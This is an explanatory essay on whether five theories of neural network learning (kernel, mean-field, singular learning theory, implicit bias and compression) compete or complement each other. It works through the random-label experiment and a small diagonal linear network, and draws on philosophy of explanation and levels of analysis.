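# Are Theories of Neural Network Learning Rivals or Complementary Descriptions?

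## The five accounts and what each one models

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters using examples. Neural networks can classify images, translate languages, and write text and code, but engineers found most of the methods for training them by trial and error. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that the field still lacks a unified framework to explain why these networks succeed. It has several partial theories, each with its own mathematics and largely its own research community. Five families of these theories, called accounts here, are kernel limits, mean-field limits, singular learning theory, the implicit bias of the optimizer, and compression. Whether they compete depends first on what each one models.

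### Networks, training and posteriors

Any deep learning system has four ingredients, in the description that Simon and colleagues give. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), a chain of simple linear and nonlinear steps that turns an input x (an image, say) and a list of parameters θ into an output. The data are n pairs of inputs and correct answers from some source that nobody can observe directly. The task is a loss L(θ), a single number for how badly the outputs miss the correct answers on those data. The learning rule starts from random parameters and repeats a small correction:

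θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

In gradient descent, the gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so the minus sign moves the parameters downhill, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The version in common use, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. An experimenter can record every weight throughout training, but theory is difficult because the ingredients interact in ways too complicated to follow.

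Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share of fresh examples from the same source that it gets wrong, and it estimates the probability of a mistake on any new example. Generalization means performance on new examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the two errors. A small gap does not guarantee a good network, because a network that gets half of the training examples and half of the fresh ones wrong has no gap.

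Bayesian statistics offers another description of learning, one without an optimizer. It begins with a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data arrive, and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The term on the left is the posterior. The term p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed answers under the setting θ, and p(D) is the average of that probability over the prior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of p(D), and lower values are better. A Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Gradient descent produces a single setting, and the definitions don't guarantee that its predictions match the Bayesian ones.

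Both descriptions rest on a map from parameters to functions. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the paper that founded the kernel account, treat training as movement in the space of functions. The map is many-to-one, meaning that different parameters can produce the same function, and Huang and Deng (2026) review two reasons for this in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. First, swapping two hidden units (neurons in an intermediate layer) along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 512 distinct units has 512 factorial equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Second, if the units are rectified linear, which means they pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

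This redundancy affects any comparison of theories. The curvature of the loss around a solution can change while the function stays the same, so a statement about parameters may not carry over to functions. A prior spread evenly over parameters gives more probability to functions that more parameter settings produce. Common losses have a single valley as functions of the network's outputs, but can have a very complicated landscape as functions of its parameters.

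### The random-label experiment

Classical statistical learning theory explains generalization by the capacity of a model class, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If a model from a low-capacity class fits the training data, it will probably do well on new data too. Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly, so the classical reasoning gives no useful guarantee that they will generalize.

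Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this worry experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architectures again with the same optimizer settings. The figures below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

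| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

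Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, which has a million images and a thousand categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for them.

Capacity is a property of the class of functions, which is the same in both columns of results, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Rademacher complexity, a standard capacity measure of how well a class can match random labels. For networks like these, it is near its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound on the gap is trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how much a learning algorithm's result depends on any single example, also fails, because it ignores the labels.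 Explicit regularization, which restrains a network with methods such as weight decay, helps only a little. Using both weight decay and augmentation raises Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The network fitted the random labels, so the optimizer cannot be confined to a small, simple part of the class with low effective capacity, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis of the puzzle. They add that the classical theorems remain true, since the experiment shows only that their conditions do not hold. Hardt and Recht draw a different lesson from the same runs in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Optimization succeeded in both runs, so a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalization.

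An explanation therefore has to cite something that differs between the two columns. Each of the five accounts has a candidate.

### Five objects of study

The kernel account models how the network's output function changes during training. Jacot and colleagues let the hidden layers grow infinitely wide and divided each neuron's input by the square root of the width. In that limit, individual parameters barely move, and the network acts as a linear model whose features stay fixed at their random initial values. A fixed function of two inputs, called the kernel, then determines how far a training step on one example shifts the output at another. For squared error, the resulting equation has an exact solution, and later work has used it to derive average-case predictions of test error. The network first learns the parts of the target that lie along the kernel's leading directions. True labels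 plausibly have much of their structure there, while random labels are spread over all directions. Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, object that the kernel regime leaves out feature learning, the change in internal representations that they regard as essential to what networks do.

In 2018 several groups, among them Mei, Montanari and Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018), studied a different infinite-width limit, in which the network's output is divided by its width. Under this scaling, neurons' weights must change by a non-negligible amount to affect the output. The mean-field account tracks a probability distribution over the weights instead of individual neurons, much as a physicist describes a gas by its density. This gives a differential equation for the distribution that describes how features form.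 If the true labels depend on a few directions in the input, the neurons can gather along those directions, which random labels don't provide. Suh and Cheng find the analysis hard to extend to deep networks, while Simon and colleagues credit later work with extending the scaling to any depth. Both can be right, because a limit can exist for deep networks before much has been proved about it. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) still lists as an open problem proving that finite mean-field networks train successfully under realistic assumptions.

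Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, models the posterior for a network of fixed size as the number of examples goes to infinity. "Singular" refers to the redundancy described above. Because whole families of settings give the same function, the posterior does not shrink to a bell curve around one point, and the usual textbook approximations fail. The theory gives an asymptotic expansion of the free energy, whose central term contains the learning coefficient, which replaces half the parameter count as the measure of complexity. Among regions of parameter space that fit equally well, the posterior comes to favour the one with the smallest coefficient. On this account the two columns differ in free energy, since no model can assign high probability to typical random labels. However, these theorems are about a posterior, and the networks in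 the experiment were trained by stochastic gradient descent. Applying them to those networks requires a further assumption about how closely the results of training resemble the posterior.

Research on implicit bias models the endpoint of training, specifically which solution the learning rule reaches when many parameter settings fit the data exactly. Consider linear regression with at least as many features as examples. If the weights start at zero, every gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, even though the loss does not include a preference for small norms. Analyses of implicit bias usually take the limit of infinite training time, often with vanishingly small steps, and typically find that the selected function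 minimizes some norm. Fitting random labels would generally require a larger norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that such results are sensitive to the parameterization, the loss and the path of optimization, and for deep nonlinear networks the precise bias is known only in special cases.

The compression account models how briefly the training labels can be encoded using the network. Suppose a receiver already has the training images and needs the labels. A sender can transmit the network's parameters at reduced precision, plus corrections for whatever the network gets wrong, and the length of this message is the description length. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels for the CIFAR-10 training set need about 166,000 bits on average under any code. A network that reproduces them has to hold that much information, roughly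 a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's parameters. True labels may allow a much shorter message. A short description implies an upper bound on test error that is valid for a finite sample and a finite network. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some bounds of this type are informative for real networks, but caution that one must choose the code (or an equivalent prior) in advance and that the bound is tight only when the data happen to suit that choice.

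Zhao compares theories of deep learning by the object each one controls and by its typical limitation, and concludes that "each framework answers a different well-posed question". The five accounts differ in similar ways.

| Account | Object it models | Question | Limit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Path of the output function during training | How does the function change, and which parts of the target come first? | Infinite width, output divided by the square root of width | Average-case prediction |
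| Mean-field | Distribution over neurons | How do the neurons reorganize to fit the data? | Infinite width, output divided by width | Equation for the evolving distribution; average-case prediction |
| Singular learning theory | Posterior over parameters | Which regions of parameter space hold the posterior as data accumulate? | Infinitely many examples, network of fixed size | Asymptotic expansion of the free energy |
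| Implicit bias | Solution that the optimizer reaches | Which of the exact fits does training select? | Infinite training time, often with vanishing steps | Selected function |
| Compression | Code for the labels | How short a message can carry the labels? | None required | Upper bound on test error |

The accounts overlap. In the kernel limit, gradient descent on squared error also converges to a minimum-norm solution. The kernel defines the norm, which measures distance from the function the network computes at its random initialization. This result belongs as much to the implicit bias account as to the kernel account.

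### A working test of rivalry

A usable test is that two accounts compete when they assign incompatible values to the same quantity of the same system, or incompatible causes to the same contrast. Differences in the objects they model and the limits they take do not by themselves settle whether they conflict.

The condition about quantities removes many apparent conflicts. Inception's test error on true labels was 14.25%. An upper bound of 40% and an average-case prediction of 14% are both consistent with that figure and with each other. A bound of 10% would contradict the prediction, and we could use the measurement to tell which was wrong. The condition that both accounts describe the same system matters as much. The kernel account predicts that hidden features don't move and the mean-field account predicts that they do, but the two scale the output differently and so describe different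 networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and co-workers that shows the effect of this scaling in a network of only 200 hidden units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions that matter for the task. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. The two accounts conflict when someone applies both to the same network, at the same width and scale, and derives different amounts of feature movement.

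Claims about causes need similar care, because the random-label experiment includes more than one comparison. Inception does far better on new images when trained with true labels than with random ones, and only the labels differ between those two cases. With true labels, it also does far better than a network with one hidden layer, which has a different architecture. A separate question is why training finds weights that work on new images, when other weights would fit the true training labels just as well but fail on those images. The optimizer could explain this while structure in the labels explains the first difference, so these explanations would not conflict.

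When two accounts address the same contrast, their causes are incompatible if they imply different results for the same intervention. If the optimizer singles out good solutions, then drawing parameters at random from all those that fit the data should ruin test accuracy. Under the volume hypothesis, good solutions fill most of that space, so test accuracy should stay high. If both factors contribute, an experiment can still measure how much each one matters.

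Researchers and philosophers can take four main positions. The first is a division of labour, in which each account covers a question that the others don't. Simon and colleagues come close to this view when they call the various perspectives on deep learning "essentially all complementary". The second is that at least some of the accounts are limits of a single theory. The third is that some of them are rivals, so evidence about actual networks should count for one and against another. The fourth is lasting pluralism, the view that researchers should keep using models that contradict one another because each leaves out something that another depends on.

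## One small network worked through under all five accounts

Few networks are simple enough to work through under every account. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved one of them exactly. Simon and colleagues give solvable models of this kind the role that the hydrogen atom has in physics. With two inputs, the network computes

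f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The network has four parameters, u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂. It is called a diagonal linear network because each hidden unit connects to a single input, which makes the weight matrices diagonal, and because there is no nonlinear step. It can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression, and differs only in how the parameters produce the coefficients b₁ and b₂.

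The training set is one example, x = (1, 2) with the answer y = 2. Every pair of coefficients on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 2 fits it exactly, including (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0.4, 0.8). These pairs give different predictions for other inputs. For x = (1, 0), the first predicts 0, the second 2 and the third 0.4.

### Where training ends

All four parameters start at the same positive number a, so both coefficients start at zero. Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared error (f(x) − 2)². The equations for the parameters are

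duᵢ/dt = 4(2 − f(x)) xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −4(2 − f(x)) xᵢvᵢ

Each parameter grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size, so the solutions are exponentials. Let s be eight times the error 2 − f(x) accumulated over training. Then uᵢ = a·exp(sxᵢ/2) and vᵢ = a·exp(−sxᵢ/2), and subtracting the squares gives

bᵢ = 2a² sinh(sxᵢ)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2, which is close to z for small z and grows exponentially for large z. Training raises s until the network fits the example, which happens when a²(sinh s + 2 sinh 2s) = 1. That equation has one solution for each a.

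| Starting value a | s at the end | Final (b₁, b₂) | Growth of the kernel's weight on inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | (0.39, 0.80) | ×1.02 and ×1.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.278 | (0.10, 0.95) | ×4.9 and ×48 |
| 0.01 | 4.603 | (0.01, 1.00) | ×50 and ×4,975 |

As a grows, the coefficients approach (0.4, 0.8), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length). As a shrinks, they approach (0, 1), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to produce sparse solutions, in which many coefficients are zero.

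The kernel account gives the first of these answers. At the start of training, this network's kernel is 8a²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′), a multiple of the ordinary inner product. If the kernel stayed fixed, training would be equivalent to linear regression started from zero, which ends at the minimum-norm fit, (0.4, 0.8).

The actual kernel changes during training, because its weight on input i grows by the factor cosh(sxᵢ), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. At a = 1 the growth is at most 8%, and the kernel prediction is off by less than 0.01 in each coefficient. At a = 0.1 the weight on the second input grows almost ten times as much as the weight on the first. This is a very small form of feature learning, since the network comes to respond more to one input than to the other.

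Small starting values favour the second input because its parameters grow exponentially at twice the rate of the first's. At a = 0.01, u₂ grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.998, while u₁ grows only tenfold. The second input's parameters therefore fit the example while the first's are still small. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in larger networks as a race. Each feature's initialization sets the distance it must cover, and its speed is proportional to its correlation with the target.

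### The norm that training minimizes

The implicit bias account aims to describe the whole range, including the values of a between the two ends. Woodworth and colleagues prove that whenever gradient flow on this network reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimizes

Q(b) = a² [q(b₁/a²) + q(b₂/a²)], with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The derivative of Q with respect to bᵢ is arcsinh(bᵢ/2a²). At the end of training this equals sxᵢ, which is the condition for a minimum of Q along the line of exact fits. At a = 0.1, Q is about 3.55 for the network's answer, lower than the 3.63 for (0, 1) and the 3.82 for (0.4, 0.8). For small z, q behaves like z²/4, which gives the ℓ2 norm. For large z, it behaves like |z| log |z|, which gives the ℓ1 norm up to slowly vanishing corrections.

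Woodworth and colleagues show that, at both ends of the range, gradient flow finds the exact fit closest to its starting point in parameter space, but in between it finds a different one. In our example with a = 0.1, the closest exact fit has coefficients (0.03, 0.99), while gradient flow ends at (0.10, 0.95).

At a = 2 the network is already close to the minimum-ℓ2 answer, giving (0.3996, 0.8002). The ℓ1 end can be much harder to reach, and for some problems a has to be exponentially small. The example above is easy because one input is twice as large as the other. With x = (1, 1.1) and y = 2, a starting value of 0.01 still gives (0.55, 1.31), far from the minimum-ℓ1 answer of (0, 1.82).

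The ℓ1 result also depends on how the starting values shrink. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) recommends a uniform initialization to reach the minimum-ℓ1 solution. If u₁ and v₁ start at a while u₂ and v₂ start at a³, b₁ grows large first and the limit is (2, 0). For networks with three or more layers, Zhao and colleagues find that the direction of the initialization affects the solution even when all parameters shrink together. Training then minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm, and in this example the solution would switch to (2, 0) if the weight on b₂ were more than twice the weight on b₁.

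Random batches have the opposite effect. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) proves that the noise from stochastic gradient descent acts like a smaller starting value, so the result lies closer to the ℓ1 end. With a single training example there is no such noise.

Whether a small value of a helps on new data depends on the true coefficients. If they are (0, 1), the sparse answer is better, and if they are (0.4, 0.8), the kernel answer is better. The difference can be large in high dimensions. When only r of d coefficients are nonzero, the minimum-ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, whereas the minimum-ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d.

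Woodworth and colleagues also looked for the transition in nonlinear networks, where they had no exact formula. They trained networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, multiplying the standard initial weights by a different constant each time. Every network fitted the training set perfectly. Test error was about 1.4% for multipliers up to 2 and about 2.4% for multipliers of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by freezing the hidden layer at its random values and training only the output layer. Standard initialization, with a multiplier of 1, put the networks just outside the kernel regime. So the starting scale matters in less artificial networks too, although these experiments don't show that Q, or anything like it, describes what they learn.

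### Copying the network

The kernel and mean-field accounts both concern very wide networks, and the example has only four parameters. A simple way to widen it is to make k identical copies and add up their outputs, multiplied by a constant c. All the copies receive the same gradients and stay identical, so the coefficients become

bᵢ = ck · 2a² sinh(sxᵢ)

Mean-field scaling sets c = 1/k, so the factor ck is 1 and the final coefficients are the same for every k. Each copy's gradient is k times smaller, so training takes k times as long unless the learning rate is k times larger. Hanin's *Neural Networks* (2026), a primer for mathematicians, raises the learning rate by this factor. The mean-field description of the copied network is a distribution with four spikes, one for each type of parameter. At a = 0.1, all four start at 0.1. The spikes for u₁ and u₂ move to 0.31 and 0.98, and those for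 v₁ and v₂ to 0.03 and 0.01.

Kernel scaling sets c = 1/√k, so ck = √k. This has the same effect on the final coefficients as replacing a² with √k·a². With 10,000 copies, √k is 100, so a starting value of 0.1 acts like a starting value of 1 in the original network, and the answer moves from (0.10, 0.95) to (0.39, 0.80). This happens because the weights in each copy need to change less. To produce b₂ = 0.80, the difference u₂² − v₂² in each copy only has to reach 0.008, which is less than the square of the starting value, 0.01.

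Width alone therefore doesn't determine the regime, which is consistent with the 200-unit experiment by Chizat and co-workers. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argue in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that the same holds for almost any parametric model.

Width does make the kernel regime easier to reach in realistic settings. Woodworth and colleagues studied a wide version with k hidden units per input, random Gaussian weights of typical size α, and no scaling of the output. The initial coefficients are of order α²√k, because random signs mostly cancel, but α²k controls the implicit bias, so a very wide network can start with an output close to zero and still be in the kernel regime. Their theorem covers a restricted class of measurements that includes the diagonal network. In simulations outside that class, where they filled in a 10-by-10 matrix from 60 of its entries, the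 switch between regimes also came near α²k = 1.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory needs a different setting, because its formulas describe a posterior as the number of examples grows. Suppose that each answer is b₁*x₁ + b₂*x₂ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where b₁* and b₂* are the true coefficients. Suppose also that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and equally large on average, and that the prior is smooth and positive over a bounded region of parameters. The average cost of using the wrong coefficients is then

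K = ½(b₁ − b₁*)² + ½(b₂ − b₂*)²

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance ε gets stricter. The volume of settings with K below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(θ−1), where θ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so four parameters would give a λ of 2.

In this network each true coefficient can be considered separately, since K is a sum of two terms that share no parameters.

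- If bᵢ* is not zero, the settings with uᵢ² − vᵢ² = bᵢ* form a smooth curve. A strip around the curve has width proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and θ = 1.
- If bᵢ* is zero, the solutions form two straight lines, uᵢ = vᵢ and uᵢ = −vᵢ, which cross at the origin. The strips around them also have width proportional to √ε, but they widen near the crossing and add a factor of log(1/ε). The result is λ = 1/2 and θ = 2.

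*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) proves that when two such terms are combined, the new λ is the sum of their λ values, and the new multiplicity is the sum of their multiplicities minus one. A dense truth such as (0.4, 0.8) has λ = 1 and θ = 1, while the sparse truth (0, 1) has λ = 1 and θ = 2. Their learning coefficients are equal, and half of what the parameter count suggests.

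The sparse truth has an advantage only through its multiplicity. In the free-energy expansion, which *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates, the terms that matter here are λ log n − (θ − 1) log log n, with natural logarithms. The sparse truth's free energy is therefore lower by log log n, which is 1.9 at a thousand examples and 2.6 at a million. The preference for sparsity is weak, because the expansion leaves out a bounded term that could easily be as large.

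If we replace the squares with cubes, so that bᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, a zero coefficient contributes 1/3 to λ instead of 1/2, with multiplicity 1, because the cubic is flatter near the origin. Lin's change-of-variables rule gives this value. Writing v as a multiple of u turns the cubic into u³ times another factor, and the area element contributes one power of u, so the contribution is half of (1 + 1)/3, or 1/3. The sparse truth then has λ = 5/6, against 1 for the dense one, and saves (log n)/6. This saving grows faster than log log n but overtakes it only at about 24 million examples.

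The same substitution leaves the ends of the implicit bias range unchanged. Woodworth and colleagues prove that higher powers still lead to the minimum-ℓ1 answer as a shrinks and the minimum-ℓ2 answer as a grows. The substitution does change how quickly the result approaches those ends as a varies. With cubes and a³ set to 0.01, to match the value of a² in the middle row of the table, training ends at (0.04, 0.98) instead of (0.10, 0.95).

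In a case closer to the original problem, every example repeats the input (1, 2), so all points on the line of exact fits match the data equally well. The exact fits then form a smooth surface in parameter space, and λ is 1/2 at every point on it, including the points that represent (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). The leading terms of the expansion are therefore the same for all of them. A smooth prior over the parameters puts extra density on coefficients near zero, but it does this near (2, 0) as well as near (0, 1), and the posterior stays spread along the line however many copies of the example are added.

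### Two codes for the coefficients

For the compression account, suppose the message has to carry n = 1,000 answers. A two-part code sends the coefficients first, then the answers encoded using them. One simple version uses one bit per coefficient to mark whether it is zero, plus ½ log₂ n bits, about 5, for each nonzero coefficient, because 1,000 noisy examples determine a coefficient only to within about 1/√n. Ignoring constants for the range of possible values, the coefficients (0, 1) take 2 + 5 = 7 bits and (0.4, 0.8) take 2 + 10 = 12.

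If all 1,000 examples repeat the input (1, 2), both pairs fit equally well and the sparse one makes the message 5 bits shorter. With isotropic inputs, the difference in fit far outweighs this saving. If the true pair is (0.4, 0.8) and the sender uses (0, 1), K is 0.1 per example, which adds about 144 bits to the second part of the message.

The 5-bit advantage depends on the choice of code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family of probability distributions, unlike a single distribution, does not determine a code, so someone has to decide how to divide the short messages among the family's members. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own parameters to decide, giving shorter descriptions to functions that occupy more parameter volume. For data drawn from a finite set of symbols, the paper proves that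 the code's excess length over the ideal code is λ log n − (θ − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. For this network at n = 1,000, the formula gives about 7.2 bits for the sparse truth and 10.0 for the dense one, which reduces the advantage of sparsity from 5 bits to 2.8.

| True coefficients | Squares: λ, θ | Cubes: λ, θ | Code with zero markers | Volume code (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 2 | 5/6, 1 | 7 bits | 7.2 bits |
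| (0.4, 0.8) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 12 bits | 10.0 bits |

### Which of these results conflict

The clearest conflict is between the fixed-kernel calculation and the exact solution for a single copy at a = 0.1. For the input (1, 0), the kernel calculation gives a trained-network output of 0.40, while the exact solution gives 0.10, which is correct. This doesn't refute the theorem behind the kernel account, because the theorem applies only in the limit of large a, or of many copies with the 1/√k scaling, and so doesn't cover this network.

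The kernel and mean-field limits give different answers for 10,000 copies at a = 0.1, but they don't conflict, because they describe networks whose outputs differ by a factor of 100 for the same parameters. The formula for Q covers both with the right effective starting value, and it agrees with the kernel prediction where the kernel stays nearly fixed.

The learning coefficient does not contradict any of these figures, because it does not depend on the starting value a or predict where gradient flow ends. A conflict arises if someone uses it to explain why the trained network is sparse at a = 0.01. When a is raised to 1, the trained network stops being sparse, even though the data, the architecture and the posterior under a given prior are unchanged, so the starting value must cause the difference.

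The two codes assign different lengths to the same coefficients, and each length is correct for its own code. Neither length describes training, so neither implies that gradient flow finds the shortest description of the data. Under the code with zero markers, this network is a counterexample to that claim. At a = 1 it settles near (0.4, 0.8), which takes 12 bits to describe, although a 7-bit description fits the training example just as well.

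## The view that the accounts answer different questions

Most of the apparent conflicts over the four-parameter network disappeared once we matched each result to the question it answers. According to the complementary view, the same is true of deep learning in general, so one account's success is not evidence against another.

Simon and colleagues make the broadest recent case for this view, going through the main perspectives in the field and giving a reason for each. The statistical perspective concerns how training picks a good function out of an enormous class, and why simple gradient methods succeed. The usual answers are that networks have a bias towards simple functions and that having very many parameters makes optimization easy. Simon and colleagues think these answers capture important principles but don't yet show how training produces the bias. In the information-theoretic perspective,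 learning is compression of the data into the network's parameters or hidden representations. Simon and colleagues expect some version of this to prove right, and ask what in the architecture and the training causes the compression. Physicists who study deep learning look for average-case predictions, as in much of the kernel and mean-field work. Singular learning theorists share this aim but start from Bayesian statistics and the geometry of the loss landscape.

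Simon and colleagues hope for a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would predict the course of training from first principles. They compare it to physics, and compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the features and circuits inside trained networks, to biology. Interpretability researchers can often say what a circuit does but have few quantitative laws. Learning mechanics would supply laws, but at too low a level to determine what anything in the network means. In an interview that the AI company Imbue published alongside the paper, Simon used the brain as an example, saying that it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone but impossible to explain why neurons fire without using atomic physics.

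LawrenceC, a sceptic who writes on the forum LessWrong, gives the view some support. LawrenceC reviewed the paper in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) and found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), LawrenceC gave the field more credit, mainly because of Greg Yang's Tensor Programs work. Yang extended mean-field scaling to deep networks and derived a rule that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. But LawrenceC still thought nothing in this literature addressed the puzzle of the random-label experiment, because it deals with "very different questions in very different regimes".

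That is a little strong, since mean-field equations can describe neurons gathering along the directions that true labels depend on. But this description assumes simple data and doesn't explain why Inception got 85.75% of new photographs right. LawrenceC's remark also points to a weakness in the complementary view, since theories that answer different questions don't compete but may all leave our original question unanswered.

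### Questions and their contrasts

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gives a test for whether two explanations answer the same question. He divides a why-question into three parts: the topic, which is the fact to explain; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives to that fact; and the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat the pear, and it helps to answer that Eve offered him an apple. If they want to know why he didn't refuse, the answer has to mention his motives. The kind of reason can also vary, as when someone asks why blood circulates. One answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that it brings oxygen to the tissues.

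*50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* describes how the philosopher Alan Garfinkel independently arrived at a similar theory. In his best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else.

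Putting facts about neural networks into this form shows where the accounts overlap.

| Fact | Rather than | Accounts that offer a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows | Falling with width, as it does under standard scaling | Mean-field, as Yang extended it |
| Hidden features change during training | Staying close to their random starting values | Kernel, mean-field |
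| Training reaches weights that work on new images | Weights that fit the same labels but fail on new images | Implicit bias, singular learning theory, and the kernel account in its limit |
| Inception gets 85.75% of new images right | About 10%, as after training on random labels | All five |

The learning-rate question has little to do with the random-label question, so progress on one is compatible with failure on the other. But all five accounts offer an explanation for the contrast between true and random labels. A defender of the complementary view therefore has to argue that they give different kinds of explanation. Mean-field theorists describe what neurons do during training, while the compression account cites the shorter message that true labels allow and doesn't describe a process. These explanations can both be correct, as with the heart and the oxygen.

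This defence needs a limit, because anyone can reclassify two rival theories as complementary by assigning each its own relevance relation. We therefore need to ask which kind of reason each theorist is offering. When two theorists both offer causes of the same contrast, we can compare their accounts.

Van Fraassen describes one such comparison, using a university that admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. If Janet applied in history and was rejected, knowing her sex gives us no further information about the outcome once we know the department. Philosophers say that the department "screens off" her sex. Volume could screen off the optimizer in the same way. If the volume hypothesis holds and changing the optimizer makes no further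 difference to test accuracy, an explanation that cites the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions adds nothing to one that cites volume. If changing the optimizer does make a difference, volume can't be the whole explanation.

### Levels in biology and computing

Biologists have argued for decades about which explanations are rivals and which are complementary. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about a behaviour: its mechanism, its development in the individual, its evolutionary history and its survival value. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) groups the first two as proximate questions and the other two as evolutionary ones. In 1988 the biologist Paul Sherman turned a version of this scheme into a rule, which Mitchell quotes in *Why integrative pluralism?*: "competition between alternatives appropriately occurs within and not among levels".

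*The levels of analysis revisited* (MacDougall-Shackleton, 2011) gives a simple example. One biologist proposes that male birds sing in spring to attract mates, and another that they sing because their testosterone rises. Evidence that testosterone causes the singing doesn't count against the idea that singing attracts mates, because the first hypothesis is about the function of singing and the second is about its mechanism.

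Researchers have applied the same reasoning to the human mind. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* traces much, if not all, of a long controversy over whether the mind consists of modules to the two sides working at different levels of analysis. Its scheme of levels builds partly on that of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for studying a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes, such as addition in a pocket calculator; the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows, such as adding digit by digit and carrying; and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that execute the procedure, such as the circuits on the calculator's chip.

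Simon and colleagues note a rough match between Marr's levels and their own analogy. The study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals, which they call its psychology, corresponds to the computational level. Interpretability corresponds to the algorithmic level and learning mechanics to the implementational one.

### Placing the accounts

The analogy fits learning mechanics awkwardly. It places learning mechanics at the level of physical parts, but the main subject of learning mechanics is gradient descent, which is an algorithm. The mismatch arises because deep learning involves two systems, the learning process and the network it produces, and each has its own three levels.

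| Level | Learning process | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Which function training produces from a given data set | Which answer the network gives to each input |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent, step by step | The features and circuits that lead to the answer |
| Implementational | Arithmetic on computer chips | Weights and activations |

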